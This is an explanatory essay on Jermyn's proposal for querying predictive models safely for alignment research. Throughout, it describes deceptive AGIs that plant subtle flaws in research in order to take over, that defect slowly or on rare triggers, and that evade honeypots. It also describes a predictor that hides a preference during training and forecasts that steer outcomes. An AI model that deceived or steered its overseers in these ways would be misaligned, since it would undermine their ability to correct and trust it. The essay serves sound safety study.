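# Adam Jermyn's "Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions": how to query a predictive model safely for alignment research

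## What the post proposes and what it assumes

*Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* is a post about using a predictive model of the world to produce research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them. The AI safety researcher Adam Jermyn published it on 21 July 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of alignment. In his earlier post *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), Jermyn assumed a model that stays accurate whatever one tells it to take as true. In this follow-up he drops that assumption and asks how much alignment research one could still safely obtain from a model whose predictions may fail in worlds very unlike ours.

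The post's basic idea is that human researchers will presumably know more about alignment in five years than they do now, so a good enough predictor could show us today what they are likely to write. But the likely author of a future text may not be human.

### Predicting observations

A predictive model, which the 2022 posts call a "generative model", is trained to predict observations of the world. Language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, are the familiar example. Jermyn considers a broader kind of model, one that can predict text, images, video, audio, the contents of a memory card, or anything else the right sensor in the right place could record.

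Take an example from the discussion under Johannes Treutlein's *Training goals for large language models* (2022), a post on which Jermyn drew: a model that sees today's newspaper and predicts tomorrow's. To condition such a model is to give it further observations to take as true. Suppose we hand it a front page, dated tomorrow, about buried treasure found in Toronto. The model will now predict follow-up stories for the day after. It will also revise its picture of the past, because treasure that turns up tomorrow was almost certainly in the ground yesterday, a point that Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, make with the same treasure. In the usual Bayesian notation,

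P(history | observation) ∝ P(observation | history) × P(history).

Each possible history gets a weight that depends on how likely it was to begin with and how likely it was to produce the observation. The formula doesn't favour the history the person asking had in mind. A newspaper hoax would also produce that front page, so the hoax keeps some weight too.

This is why it matters that one can condition only on observations. The model learned from recorded data and has no separate input for facts. In the comments on the first post, Jermyn considers it fair to condition on the existence of physical newspapers reporting that "BigLab" has solved the alignment problem, or on a camera ten kilometres above New York taking a picture consistent with people walking in the street. He also allows the condition that hard drives hold data consistent with Reddit posts claiming that "BigCo" has perfected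 its interpretability tools (tools for working out what happens inside a model). He disallows conditioning on BigLab having solved alignment or BigCo's tools being perfect, because he does not see how anyone could operationalize these conditions. He also disallows "Alice is not deceptive", where Alice is a simulated researcher introduced below.

A commenter replied that the permitted conditions still allow worlds where everyone is mistaken. BigCo may announce a solution that does not work, and an early deceptive AI may have helped cause the mistake. Jermyn agreed entirely. Choosing a better newspaper cannot close the gap between what is reported and what is true, and most of the difficulties in the second post come from that gap.

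### Alice and the patient researchers

The first post contains two plans. In one, the model predicts the words of a superhuman alignment researcher, Alice, who introduces herself as the best in the world and then answers a human's questions. If her answers do well on a benchmark of research tasks, she may be what she appears to be, but she may also be a lucky and overconfident human, or an AI with a different goal (paperclips, in Jermyn's example) that cooperates only until it can take over.

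Jermyn handles the overconfident human by adding evidence of ability to the prompt. One version includes 132 theorems with Alice's proofs. But proofs that humans already know cannot show that she surpasses the best humans, so a later version has her claim solutions to 47 open problems, which three machine proof checkers and seven well-regarded researchers have confirmed. An Alice who had already seized power could have rigged the checkers and manipulated the researchers, so Jermyn proposes starting the interview by asking her for some of the proofs and checking them in our own world.

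Jermyn proposes using honeypots, which are tempting opportunities to defect, against the deceptive Alice. In the first, humanity has bound itself to hand over its military hardware and factories to any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that passes a certain test, through a mechanism that also does people great harm. An aligned AI would decline because of the harm, while a misaligned one would gain by accepting. The person querying the model then has it predict what people in that world observe, and looks for signs of a takeover. But humanity surrendering with no questions asked would look suspicious, and a careful Alice might commit in advance to refusing offers that look like tests. So Jermyn makes the offer more believable by having it come from a single country, perhaps one facing destruction in a war, in return for help against its enemy. His last version specifies only that some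 opportunity exists which harms humans and benefits an AGI more than the harmless alternatives do. The model fills in the rest with whatever is most probable, which leaves fewer oddities for Alice to notice.

The honeypots still miss an Alice who defects slowly. She could nudge human culture towards paperclips over a million years, and each step would look like our own choice. Another Alice might wait for a rare trigger, such as a date whose cryptographic hash ends in a particular string. Closer inspection doesn't help much either because, as a commenter pointed out, the more someone studies a subtle manipulator's output, the more chances it has to manipulate them.

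The second plan, "Patient Research", does not involve Alice. Its prompt describes a world in which humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities in the year 2000. Chips with more than 10,000 transistors become controlled substances, computers refuse to run unsigned software, and 2% of GDP goes to the alignment problem. These measures last 2,000 years. People sometimes break the ban, but nobody builds a system with human-level abilities. In the year 4000, researchers publish a textbook on aligning superhuman AGI, with proofs, and over the following century other researchers and purpose-built proof checkers verify it. The prompt ends where the textbook begins, and the model predicts the contents.

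Jermyn recognizes that he might have underestimated the time or money the problem needs. If so, the most probable worlds that fit the description could be ones where somebody did build an AGI, or where the researchers are confused. As a safeguard, he proposes drawing several textbooks from worlds with different timelines and budgets, comparing them, and running the proofs through checkers built in our world.

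By the time of the follow-up, Jermyn favored relying on human researchers. He suspected that no amount of work on honeypots would guarantee an aligned agent, which is understandable because the method requires people to catch out an agent smarter than they are. Patient Research avoids this problem as long as the ban holds, because the predicted world then contains no such agent. Two thousand years should also be enough for humans to solve alignment if they can solve it at all. Jermyn thought the approach would do really well with a perfect predictive model.

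### Futures only

No predictive model will be perfect, and Jermyn had already noted at the end of *Conditioning Generative Models* that his plans depended heavily on the model staying accurate under any condition. In the follow-up, he makes a weaker assumption and trusts the model on futures consistent with the observations in its training data, but not on altered pasts.

His reason is that a model may keep reproducing features of its training data even when the condition makes them unlikely. Suppose we condition on events that ought to have prevented the industrial revolution. Airplanes are common in the training data, so the model may produce a history that industrializes anyway and has airplanes. It would then be sampling from a narrow and improbable set of histories, those that both satisfy the condition and resemble the training data. Jermyn expects many kinds of unpredictable output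 from such a set.

Patient Research has the same problem. The ban starts in 2000, but the training data cover another two decades and are full of machine learning. Like the stray airplane, a graphics processor or a whole AI laboratory could appear in a predicted world that is supposed to have neither. The plan's safety depends on the ban, which is the part of the prediction that the training data contradict most directly.

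So every condition must concern observations dated after the end of the training data. That excludes the ban of 2000 and any other change to history, but allows a ban that starts next year. In principle, one could still condition on some altered pasts by training only on data from before the change, which would then lie in the model's future. But these models need enormous amounts of data, and Jermyn thinks a cut-off before the Internet would probably leave too little.

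Awkwardly, the restriction means that the predicted researchers start from the present instead of from 2000, as they did under the old plan. Powerful AI was a long way off in 2000, but the chips and laboratories already exist now, and the questions have to cover future years when someone may build an AGI.

### Two routes to a deceptive AGI

Jermyn mainly wants to avoid accidentally asking for a future that contains a deceptive AGI, meaning a highly capable AI that hides its harmful aims. An AI inside a prediction can't act directly in our world, but people here will read the predicted text and act on it. The AGI could pose as a human producing excellent alignment research, but include a subtle flaw that would let it take over once we built a system based on that research. Jermyn describes this as importing the AGI into our world. Even a model that isn't highly capable could pose this risk,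 since Hubinger and colleagues point out that a rough guess at what a malign superintelligence would write could be dangerous.

One way to get such a future is to ask the model to predict far past the end of its training data, a distance called the horizon. Jermyn thinks a world fifty years from now has a decent chance of containing a deceptive AGI. Because an accurate model will reflect that chance, a naive request for alignment research from fifty years in the future may well return the AGI's work.

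An unlikely condition can cause the same problem over a much shorter horizon. Suppose we condition on seeing, next year, what appears to be a perfect solution to alignment. Human researchers are very unlikely to produce one in a year. A deceptive AGI that had taken over and wanted to look helpful is also unlikely, but if it existed, it could easily stage the observation. In the formula above, the first factor is large for the AGI and tiny for the humans, which raises the AGI's share of the total.

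The same worry had come up in the comments on the first post, about the patient researchers themselves. One commenter had guessed that a world without simulations might have a powerful religion that distrusts computers. Another answered that a more likely explanation was a deceptive AGI that took over some years earlier and now puts its world through "a bunch of weird dances" so that we will simulate it and let it copy itself into our world. This commenter argued that we assume our present world is safe, but conditioning on a future that is very improbable given the present puts more weight on other, possibly unsafe pasts. Someone replied by asking why strange behaviour by an AI should be a better explanation than humans happening to do something strange. The answer depends on how strange the condition is and how likely an AGI was in the first place.

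Jermyn therefore wants strategies that both make a deceptive AGI less likely and speed up alignment research. These aims conflict because asking for more years of research means predicting further into the future, when a deceptive AGI is more likely, and asking for suspiciously good research makes it more likely that such an AGI produced it.

### The predictor's own honesty

So far the deceiver has been an AI inside the predicted world. The predictor is an AI as well, and Jermyn simply assumes that it is inner-aligned: it really is trying to do what its training rewarded, which is to predict later observations from earlier ones. (He adds a rule against queries that lead the model to predict its own use, since such predictions might fulfil themselves.)

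Treutlein illustrates what could happen otherwise with a model that has learned a preference for the word "banana" from texts about fruit. If the model cares only about its next prediction, it will use the word in the wrong places and training will correct it. If it cares about the future, it may recognize that training would remove the preference, and avoid the word until training is over, so that it looks like an excellent predictor. A model with more serious aims could make good predictions throughout training and then skew its answers to new prompts to steer alignment research in the direction it prefers.

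Jermyn's argument would fail if the model had stopped predicting, because all his precautions work by changing which world it predicts. Choosing a short horizon and a mild condition would not make such a model's answers trustworthy. Treutlein also gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. To predict human writing well, a model must already be able to represent agents that plan and deceive, so it might need to change very little to become one.

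The restriction to futures is still necessary if the model is inner aligned, because a model that aims only to predict can still include airplanes in a scenario that shouldn't have them.

### Does the model have to simulate a world?

One commenter on the first post doubted that such a machine was possible, and called treating predictive models as oracles that can simulate entire worlds "Sci-Fi, even by LessWrong standards" (LessWrong is the Alignment Forum's larger sister site). The commenter argued that simulating two thousand years of history faithfully would take an astronomical amount of computation, and that a less demanding simulation would soon drift away from anything likely to happen. The commenter added that capable systems don't usually work by simulation. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold.

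Jermyn accepted the point about AlphaFold and said he had been using the word "simulation" loosely. He only needs a model that predicts observations *as if* they came from a simulation. He imagines one that predicts human patterns of thought very well and includes some basic physical facts, such as that human bodies are fragile, without representing individual cells. He also thought it plausible that models with enormous computing power, capable of fairly sophisticated simulation, would arrive before AGI became a serious threat. Under the second post, he added that the computation required should grow more slowly than the length of history covered, since a capable model can take shortcuts.

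This disposes of the cells and most of the expense. The commenter had a second point, though, and it is the better one. If the model does not work through the 2,000 years, then the story of the ban may only "prime" its imagination before it writes a textbook, and it is hard to see how that is safer than asking for the textbook outright. (When the commenter wondered why one should not just put a direct question to the model, the answer was that it predicts the next observation and nothing guarantees that a true answer comes next.)

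Jermyn could reply that the model can skip most of the history as long as it gets the authorship right. A historian doesn't need to reconstruct the monastery day by day to be confident that no computer wrote a medieval chronicle. Similarly, the model would have to infer from the ban that humans wrote the textbook, then predict what humans with that much time would have written. The ban protects us if the model makes this inference, but not if it merely produces the sort of text that tends to follow such a preamble. Jermyn assumes that the model extends correctly to futures consistent with its data, which amounts to assuming it will make the inference, and he offers no test that would distinguish the two cases.

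## Choosing what to ask, and how unlikely a condition may be

The mildest request in Jermyn's follow-up is for a copy of the Alignment Forum as it will look five years from now, with no condition attached. This would put us about five years ahead. There is a small chance that a deceptive AGI emerges in that time and writes some of the posts. Anyone who finds that chance too high can ask for the forum as it will look in three years, or in one.

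A slightly bolder query also conditions on researchers spending more of their time on the problems we consider most important, perhaps by showing the model next year's workshop programs. Researchers change topics all the time, so this condition is unlikely to make the model predict that an AGI is behind the change. How much the query helps depends on whether we picked the right problems.

To find out, Jermyn would ask the predicted researchers what they regret. His prompt introduces a note titled "What I wish we had worked on 5 years ago", which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano posts to the forum in 2027. We might disagree with the note, but we would learn the pitfalls of a research agenda without spending five years on it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using the same approach to ask how best to condition a predictive model. Humans are more likely to make progress on that question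 than to solve alignment, so the model is less likely to predict that an AI wrote the answer. The predicted researchers may also conclude that no safe method exists, in which case a careful laboratory that had relied on predictive models would have wasted its lead.

Jermyn would run all these queries many times and combine them, using the regrets from some futures to choose the directions for others. He calls this a special case of factored cognition, which splits a hard problem into parts that people can work on separately. People in our world read the answers and choose the next questions, and the predicted researchers don't consult the model.

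### Breadth and depth

Twenty runs of five years each contain a hundred years of work by the whole field, but no line of thought in them is longer than five years. That suits a broad problem with many separate parts. Jermyn worries that alignment may instead be a deep problem that needs serial research, in which each step depends on the one before, and extra runs would not help much with that.

Asking for research from further in the future would yield more of it but also give a deceptive AGI more time to emerge. Another option is to predict five years of research, condition on that research existing today, and ask for the next five years. But humans would need five years to produce that research, so if it all appears overnight, a powerful AGI is almost certainly involved, and that AGI may be deceptive. Repeating the process increases this risk, because ten years of research appearing overnight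 is even less likely than five.

Hubinger and colleagues see a limit to this compounding. Eventually the model will correctly infer that a predictive model like itself wrote the research, but it won't necessarily predict that such a model is aligned.

### Two ways to buy time

For longer serial research, the predicted researchers need more years before anyone builds an AGI. To provide them, Jermyn suggested conditioning on a US ban on exporting machine learning chip designs. American companies design most of these chips, but factories abroad make them, so a ban would set production back a few years while the US built new factories. Jermyn considered this a fairly mild condition because the US has a long history of misguided protectionism and could treat chips as a matter of national security.

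Hubinger and colleagues add harsher events, such as a solar flare, a disaster that destroys chip factories, or a nuclear war that enough alignment researchers survive. These events only have to slow AI in the predicted world without being too unlikely; they don't have to be desirable.

Jermyn's bold proposal aims for thousands of years of research. He imagines a religion whose followers see dignity only in the fruits of human work, and which becomes so prominent that people turn from AI to other pursuits, such as exploring space. But a deceptive AGI manipulating humanity would be a good explanation for a whole series of unlikely changes in human values that all lead away from AI.

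So the order matters. The first step is to make AGI extremely unlikely in the relevant period, because an AGI that nobody has built cannot cause the change in values. The second is to steer civilization with very mild conditions at first, perhaps one month at a time, to find a likely path on which humans lose interest in AGI by themselves, and the millennia of research come after that.

A commenter doubted that this plan was competitive, arguing that we will probably build an AI that threatens our existence before we have a model that can predict a thousand years of an alternative history. Jermyn was not sure. He thought generative models had a huge lead in general capability and expected them to keep it until AI became dangerous, but he allowed that the dangerous model might come first. He hoped that promising results over short spans would justify using much more computing power on longer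 ones.

This condition has another problem besides computing power. A civilization that has followed a religion of human work for a thousand years is surely as unlike ours as the altered pasts that Jermyn rules out, so the model may fail there too, even though the condition is about the future.

### The chip controls that followed

Eleven weeks after Jermyn's post, the United States did restrict chip exports. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced rules that limit China's ability to buy advanced chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors. The rules target only China's access, mainly for military reasons, and do not stop American companies from sending designs to factories elsewhere. BIS also issued a temporary license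 for some manufacturing of goods for use outside China, to limit disruption to the supply chain.

The US has since loosened some chip controls and tightened others. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold to China* (2026). The US still bans sales of its most advanced chips to China, and in November 2026 it issued rules against renting them through data centers in third countries, the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026). The same rules make it harder for chip manufacturers to show that an order from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls, the law firm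 Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). This change is closer to Jermyn's idea, but it concerns who designed a chip, not whether an American design may leave the country.

Jermyn was right that US restrictions on chip exports were plausible. But if someone in the summer of 2022 had conditioned on a headline about new US limits on exporting AI chips, the actual controls would have fitted it, and they were meant to keep chips from China, not to move the world's production to America. To get the delay, one would have to condition on observations of it, such as idle factories abroad. Each such detail makes the condition less likely.

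### The price of an unlikely condition

How unlikely can a condition be before it becomes dangerous? James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, give a formula. They call a predicted world natural if no deceptive AGI is arranging events in it. Let *n* be the probability that the model's prediction is natural when we add no condition, and let *c* be the probability that a natural world meets our condition. They assume that a deceptive AGI knows what we will ask for and arranges it with probability 1. Natural worlds that meet the condition then have a total weight of *n* × *c*, while manipulated worlds keep their full weight of 1 − *n*. The chance of a natural result is therefore

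nc / (nc + 1 − n).

Suppose *n* is 0.99, so that the model starts with a 1% chance of a manipulated world.

| Natural probability of the condition (*c*) | Chance of a natural result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 9% |

The condition reduces safety only slightly until its probability falls close to the 1% that the model initially assigned to the AGI. As the probability falls further, safety drops quickly.

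Lucassen also asks when we should predict a plan and when we should simply carry it out. If we carry it out in our own world, which we assume is natural, it succeeds with probability *c*. If we predict a world where it succeeded and copy the results, we do well whenever the result is natural. Predicting is better if nc/(nc + 1 − n) > c. Dividing by *c* and rearranging gives

c < 2 − 1/n.

When *n* is 0.99, predicting is the better choice if the plan is less than about 99% likely to succeed. When *n* is 0.6, predicting is better only if the plan has less than a one-in-three chance of success, and when *n* is 0.5 or below, it is never better. Lucassen guessed in 2022 that *n* was high and our plans were poor, so we should usually predict. He warned that recent training data might push *n* below 0.5.

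This comparison is rather generous to prediction because it counts a failed plan as a total loss, just like being deceived, whereas a failed research plan usually leaves us free to try something else. At *c* = 0.001 it favors predicting by 9% to 0.1%, although a deceptive AGI would then write the answer nine times out of ten. Lucassen's separate rule is never to use a condition whose probability is below the odds of a manipulated world multiplied by the odds of success with the best alternative. With *n* at 0.99, the odds of a manipulated world are 1 to 99, so the limit is about 1% if the alternative has an even chance of success and about 4% if it has an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1. In practice he would stay well above these limits, since going near them would require extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

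Hubinger and colleagues give a simpler limit. If the model assigns a lower probability to a condition than to a malign superintelligence already existing, we should expect that superintelligence to have written the output. Setting *c* to 1 − *n* in the formula gives n/(1 + n), just under one half, as in the third row of the table. No condition on the future can remove an AGI that already exists, and uncertainty about other laboratories' work could make the model's starting probability that one exists quite high.

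The model's probabilities matter here, not ours. We may think a nuclear war is fairly likely, while the model has learned enough about international politics to assign it a probability close to zero. Conditioning on the war would then be dangerous, and we wouldn't notice. Hubinger and colleagues think we should be able to avoid this for future events by first getting the model to output the probabilities it assigns to them.

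Conditioning on Jermyn's chip ban also raises the chance that a deceptive AGI already exists. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives a 1% chance that a deceptive AGI already exists and a 10% chance that one emerges in the next five years, and that the ban would halve the 10%. Without the condition, the chance that the five years stay natural is 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%. With the condition, this rises to 93% if the ban had a 50% chance of happening anyway. If the ban had only a 10% chance, it falls to 86%, because the condition raises the chance of an existing AGI by more than it lowers the chance of a new one. With these numbers, the ban has to be at least about 15% likely to be worth including.

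The redirected civilization looks much worse. Moving one month at a time helps us find a likely path, but the probabilities of the steps still multiply. Ten years of monthly conditions, each 90% likely given the earlier ones, have a joint probability of about three in a million.

However, splitting a request can help. Suppose we need two independent results, each with a natural probability of 1%. If we ask for both in one run, the chance of a natural answer is about 1%. If we ask in two independent runs, each answer has an even chance of being natural, so we get two natural answers about a quarter of the time. This is another reason to prefer problems that can be divided into parts. The advantage disappears for more likely results, and *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* recommends asking for those together. Predicting the whole plan is also always better than predicting one independent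 step and carrying out the other ourselves.

A risk of a few percent can still be worth taking. In another of Lucassen's examples, we expect to solve alignment in 35 years and AGI to arrive in 25, each with a standard deviation of five years. If the two dates are independent, we finish in time with a probability of about 8%. A five-year lead raises this to 24%. Even if one prediction in ten were manipulated, we would lose only about two of the sixteen points gained.

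### Can the AGI match any condition?

These figures assume that an AGI would meet our condition with probability 1. To do so, it would have to work out what people would ask for in a world where it does not exist, and care enough to arrange it. Lucassen explains that an AGI that owns whole galaxies would need few of its resources to produce a thousand years of fake research, and might gain influence in another world by doing so. Hubinger and colleagues grant that not every malign superintelligence would care about fooling us.

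If the AGI meets the condition only with probability *p*, its weight in the formula shrinks from 1 − *n* to (1 − *n*)*p*. For a condition with a natural probability of 1%, lowering *p* from 1 to 0.1 raises the chance of a natural result from 50% to 91%. The lowest natural probability that a condition can safely have falls in proportion to *p*.

Jermyn noticed how much depended on this assumption and suggested a way to weaken it. We could think of ten equally useful conditions and choose one at random. An AGI could do no better than guess, so *p* would be at most 0.1. There might even be a thousand weather patterns that would each push politics in a useful direction.

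Lucassen replied with an example in which choosing the condition at random gains nothing over using a broader condition. Take four useful events, no two of which can happen together, each with a natural probability of 1/8, and pick one at random. A natural world produces that event with probability 1/8, and an AGI guesses it with probability 1/4, so conditioning on it doubles the odds of manipulation. We could instead condition on "one of these four happens". That has a natural probability of 1/2, and an AGI can always arrange it, so the odds also double. If each event had a probability of 1/4, the random choice would not raise the odds, but one of the four would then be certain to happen anyway.

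Jermyn concluded that one should use the least specific condition that works. Lucassen agreed but wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on random choice.

Random choice may still have a practical use. A newspaper page has to report some particular weather. If we pick the weather at random, we can show the model a specific page, and only the improbability of the broad condition matters. The same reasoning applies to incidental details, such as the exact wording of an invented press release. That wording is extremely improbable, but if we choose it at random, an AGI can't foresee it either, so this improbability cancels out.

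### Risk across many runs

Jermyn's plan of combining many queries is risky because a single manipulated answer could be enough for disaster. If each run independently has a 1% chance of being manipulated, the chance that at least one of twenty is manipulated is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Hubinger and colleagues point out that we should expect to encounter one deceptive AGI in roughly 1/*r* runs, where *r* is the risk per run. At a 1% risk, that is a hundred runs, and the chance of encountering at least one by then is 63%.

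But if the model's predictions already accurately reflect whether deceptive AGIs are likely, and only we are uncertain, then either all the runs are manipulated or none are. If we think there is a 1% chance that they all are, the total risk is 1% whether we do twenty runs or a thousand.

Lucassen expects some of this correlation, since the model should be much less uncertain about the world than we are. But a deceptive AGI could weaken the correlation by hiding from the Internet, where the model gets its information. Hiding need not change the average probability the model gives to such an AGI, but it leaves the model less certain either way, so more of the outcome depends on chance in each run.

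Hubinger and colleagues also consider running several similar queries and taking the most common answer, which could filter out an occasional manipulated one. This works only if generating a manipulated answer is harmless in itself. It might be harmful if the predicted AGI would try to hack the computer running the model.

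## Keeping the model from predicting itself

The predicted world may also include the model itself. Its builders intend to use it, so an accurate prediction of the next five years should include researchers who ask it questions and act on the answers. To predict what those researchers write, the model must predict the answers it would give them.

Suppose researchers ask the model which line of alignment research will succeed, and everyone then works on the one it predicts. Several different answers might come true this way. An answer that comes true once people hear it is a fixed point, and Jermyn's rule is that the model should not search for one. He expects such a search to steer the future in a particular direction, probably a simple one, that nobody asked for.

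The rule forbids recursive use, such as asking for scenarios in which researchers use the model to simulate researchers who use the model. It allows questions in sequence, as in Jermyn's plan to combine many queries. The distinction is not entirely clear. Hubinger and colleagues warn that feeding a model's output straight back into it might lead a more agentic model to choose its early answers to make the later ones easier to predict. When a commenter asked whether importing future research into the present might also cause recursion, Jermyn replied that he was "pretty concerned" about it.

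### A forecast that causes a bank run

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In a slight variation on the example, if the newspaper publishes a 10% chance of a run, most depositors stay calm and the true chance is 10%. If it publishes a 98% chance, they become frightened and the true chance is 98%. Both forecasts are fixed points and perfectly calibrated.

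They do not score equally well, though. Language models usually train on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. For a calibrated forecast *p*, the expected loss is

−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

This is 0.325 at 10% and 0.098 at 98%. A predictor that picks the most accurate forecast will therefore announce 98% and cause the run. It doesn't need a goal of harming the bank to do this, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict.

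In the original example, the chance of a run after the predictor announces *p* is *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9), which gives fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected loss, but the predictor can do better than either by exaggerating. Its expected loss is lowest, at about 0.25, when it announces 97%, which produces a true chance of about 94%. It then causes the run and also misstates its probability. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point.

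Hubinger and colleagues worry about the same incentive on a larger scale, because very predictable worlds are not generally good, and dead humans are easier to predict than live ones. People might refuse to act on a forecast that looks catastrophic, but their refusal would only favour predictable futures that *look* good, and humans are poor judges of complicated futures. Even an obviously bad forecast can come true if acting on it makes sense for each person individually. For example, shareholders who hear that the price will fall are each better off selling, which pushes the price down.

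### What training does not settle

Training on past data neither rewards nor penalizes this behaviour. The text already exists when the model predicts it, so the model cannot gain by influencing it. But the data also contain no case where the model's forecast could be expected to change the outcome but didn't, so training doesn't teach the model to ignore its influence. How it answers questions about the future depends on how it generalizes. Many people in the data reason about the effects of forecasts, and the model could learn from them to take its own influence into account.

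*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists this kind of generalization as one of four ways the problem could arise. The other three are that a model might search possible predictions for the one with the best expected score, that developers might select among whole models by their success, and that developers might replace today's training methods.

Treutlein adds a subtler problem, which arises if earlier copies of the model wrote some of the training text. The model may infer that its copies probably produce the same output it does, and so treat its own choice as evidence of what that text contains. In Treutlein's extreme case, the output hacks the training process and makes itself the only training example. If the model predicts this output, that is evidence that its copies did too, which would make the prediction correct.

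Treutlein suggests fixing this by dividing models into ordered groups. Each group learns only from the output of earlier groups, and the first learns only from human text, so any chain of models predicting models ends with humans. Jermyn replied that the problem starts at the first step, whenever a model has to simulate itself.

### Better scoring rules

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a different score can nearly remove the incentive when a forecast has only two outcomes. If we know a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome, we can design a score whose best forecast is as close to the truth as we like. But such a score makes accuracy enormously more important at some probabilities than at others, and it still rewards some fixed points more than others. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero, and a page of text has vastly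 more than three possible outcomes.

Changing the procedure works better. We can adjust the forecast to fit the world's response while treating that response as given, then let the world respond again, and repeat. Under suitable conditions this leads to a fixed point, but the starting forecast determines which one, not the score. In the original bank example, starting below 60% leads to 10%, and starting above 60% leads to 90%. The forecast is then honest and the procedure no longer selects among futures by score, though it may still reach the fixed point that is worse for the bank.

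Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each way people might respond. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give Covid-19 as an example. If a forecast of many cases makes the government impose social distancing, which then prevents those cases, there may be no single forecast that is correct. There are still correct forecasts for what happens with distancing and what happens without it. But Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail to elicit these conditional forecasts.

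Hudson explains why with an example from earlier work. We want the action most likely to succeed, and the true chances are 50% for the first action and 25% for the second. If the predictor gives the true chances, we choose the first, and the predictor's expected log loss is 0.69. If it gives the first only a 20% chance, we choose the second, which is the worse action, but the predictor's expected loss falls to 0.56 because that action's outcome is easier to predict.

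Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and score each one relative to the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering us towards a predictable action, because that helps its competitors just as much. In a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained this way did not learn to steer, and the same training reduced steering in models that had already learned it. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules like this one can work, so the right incentive is unlikely to arise by accident.

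These results help most when someone eventually sees the outcome. If we ask Jermyn's model about a future in which the US bans exports of chip designs, and the ban never happens, we can't score the prediction. We would have to hope that the honesty the model learned on ordinary forecasts carries over to predictions like this one.

### Answers that nobody reads

We can change which world the model predicts instead of changing the score. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle", an AI that answers as if nobody would ever read its answer. A mechanism occasionally and randomly hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the true outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer, but the oracle shuts down first and gets no reward. Since only hidden answers can earn a reward, the oracle's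 best strategy is to predict what happens when its answer stays hidden.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network as the oracle, predicting the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast, the oracle learns to predict 6, and the company earns 7.8 when people read that prediction. A self-fulfilling forecast would have been 10.5. The oracle's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones.

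This inaccuracy is a drawback of the method, but sometimes it is what we want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a warning about a future danger should describe what happens if nobody hears the warning. It also proposes a version in which the hiding takes place only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning.

Treutlein observes that this kind of reasoning is compatible with training a language model only on existing text, but not with training it on people's ratings of its answers, which directly rewards the model for influencing the raters.

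For Jermyn's model, the simplest equivalent would be to condition on nobody using it. But people are already discussing such models and planning to use them, so they are very unlikely to build one and then leave it alone. A deceptive AGI would again be a good explanation if they did, so a condition meant to keep the model out of its own predictions makes a worse AI more likely to appear in them.

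Hubinger and colleagues suggest a more careful condition, in which people commit in advance to ignoring the model's output if a quantum random number generator produces a certain number, and we condition on that number coming up. The commitment is plausible, and no AGI can control a truly random draw. However, we can condition only on *seeing* the number, and an AGI might have hacked the generator to display it. People in the predicted world might also take such a convenient draw as evidence that they are in a simulation and start behaving differently.

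Even with a perfect draw, our model's answer could still matter because of other predictors. If another laboratory's model predicts what ours would have said, and people read that prediction, our model's answer matters even though nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke ran into a small version of this problem. If one oracle's answer stays hidden, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might predict that people will read the second one's answer.

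Hubinger and colleagues conclude that we probably need predicted worlds with no powerful AI. This is stricter than the requirement in the previous sections, where an aligned AI would have done no harm.

### Jermyn's two ways out

Jermyn first suggests ending the training data so early that the model doesn't appear in them and nobody would plausibly build it during the predicted years. He considers this robust but limiting. If a laboratory finishes its model in 2030 and wants five years of research without any predictors, the data must end by 2025. The model will then predict research from 2025 to 2030, years that have already passed.

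This approach gives us alternative versions of recent history rather than a head start on future research. We could still learn a lot from them, for example by conditioning on researchers having chosen different problems. But no line of thought in them can run longer than the time between the end of the training data and the first predictor.

Hubinger and colleagues point out another weakness. The model may have one piece of information about the years after its data end, which is that somebody built it. It might take this as given and predict only histories that lead to its own creation, perhaps earlier than it really happened.

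The second suggestion is to condition on an early event that stops people from using the model, such as a worldwide shortage of graphics processors or a ban on generative models. Jermyn thinks this is much better than conditioning only on people not using the model, because such an event also makes other advanced AI less likely. He admits that this approach may still raise the overall chance of a deceptive AGI.

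A chip shortage would also have to come before anyone finishes the model, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. If the data run almost up to that date, little time remains for a shortage. A ban could come later, but it is less likely because people everywhere would have to obey it.

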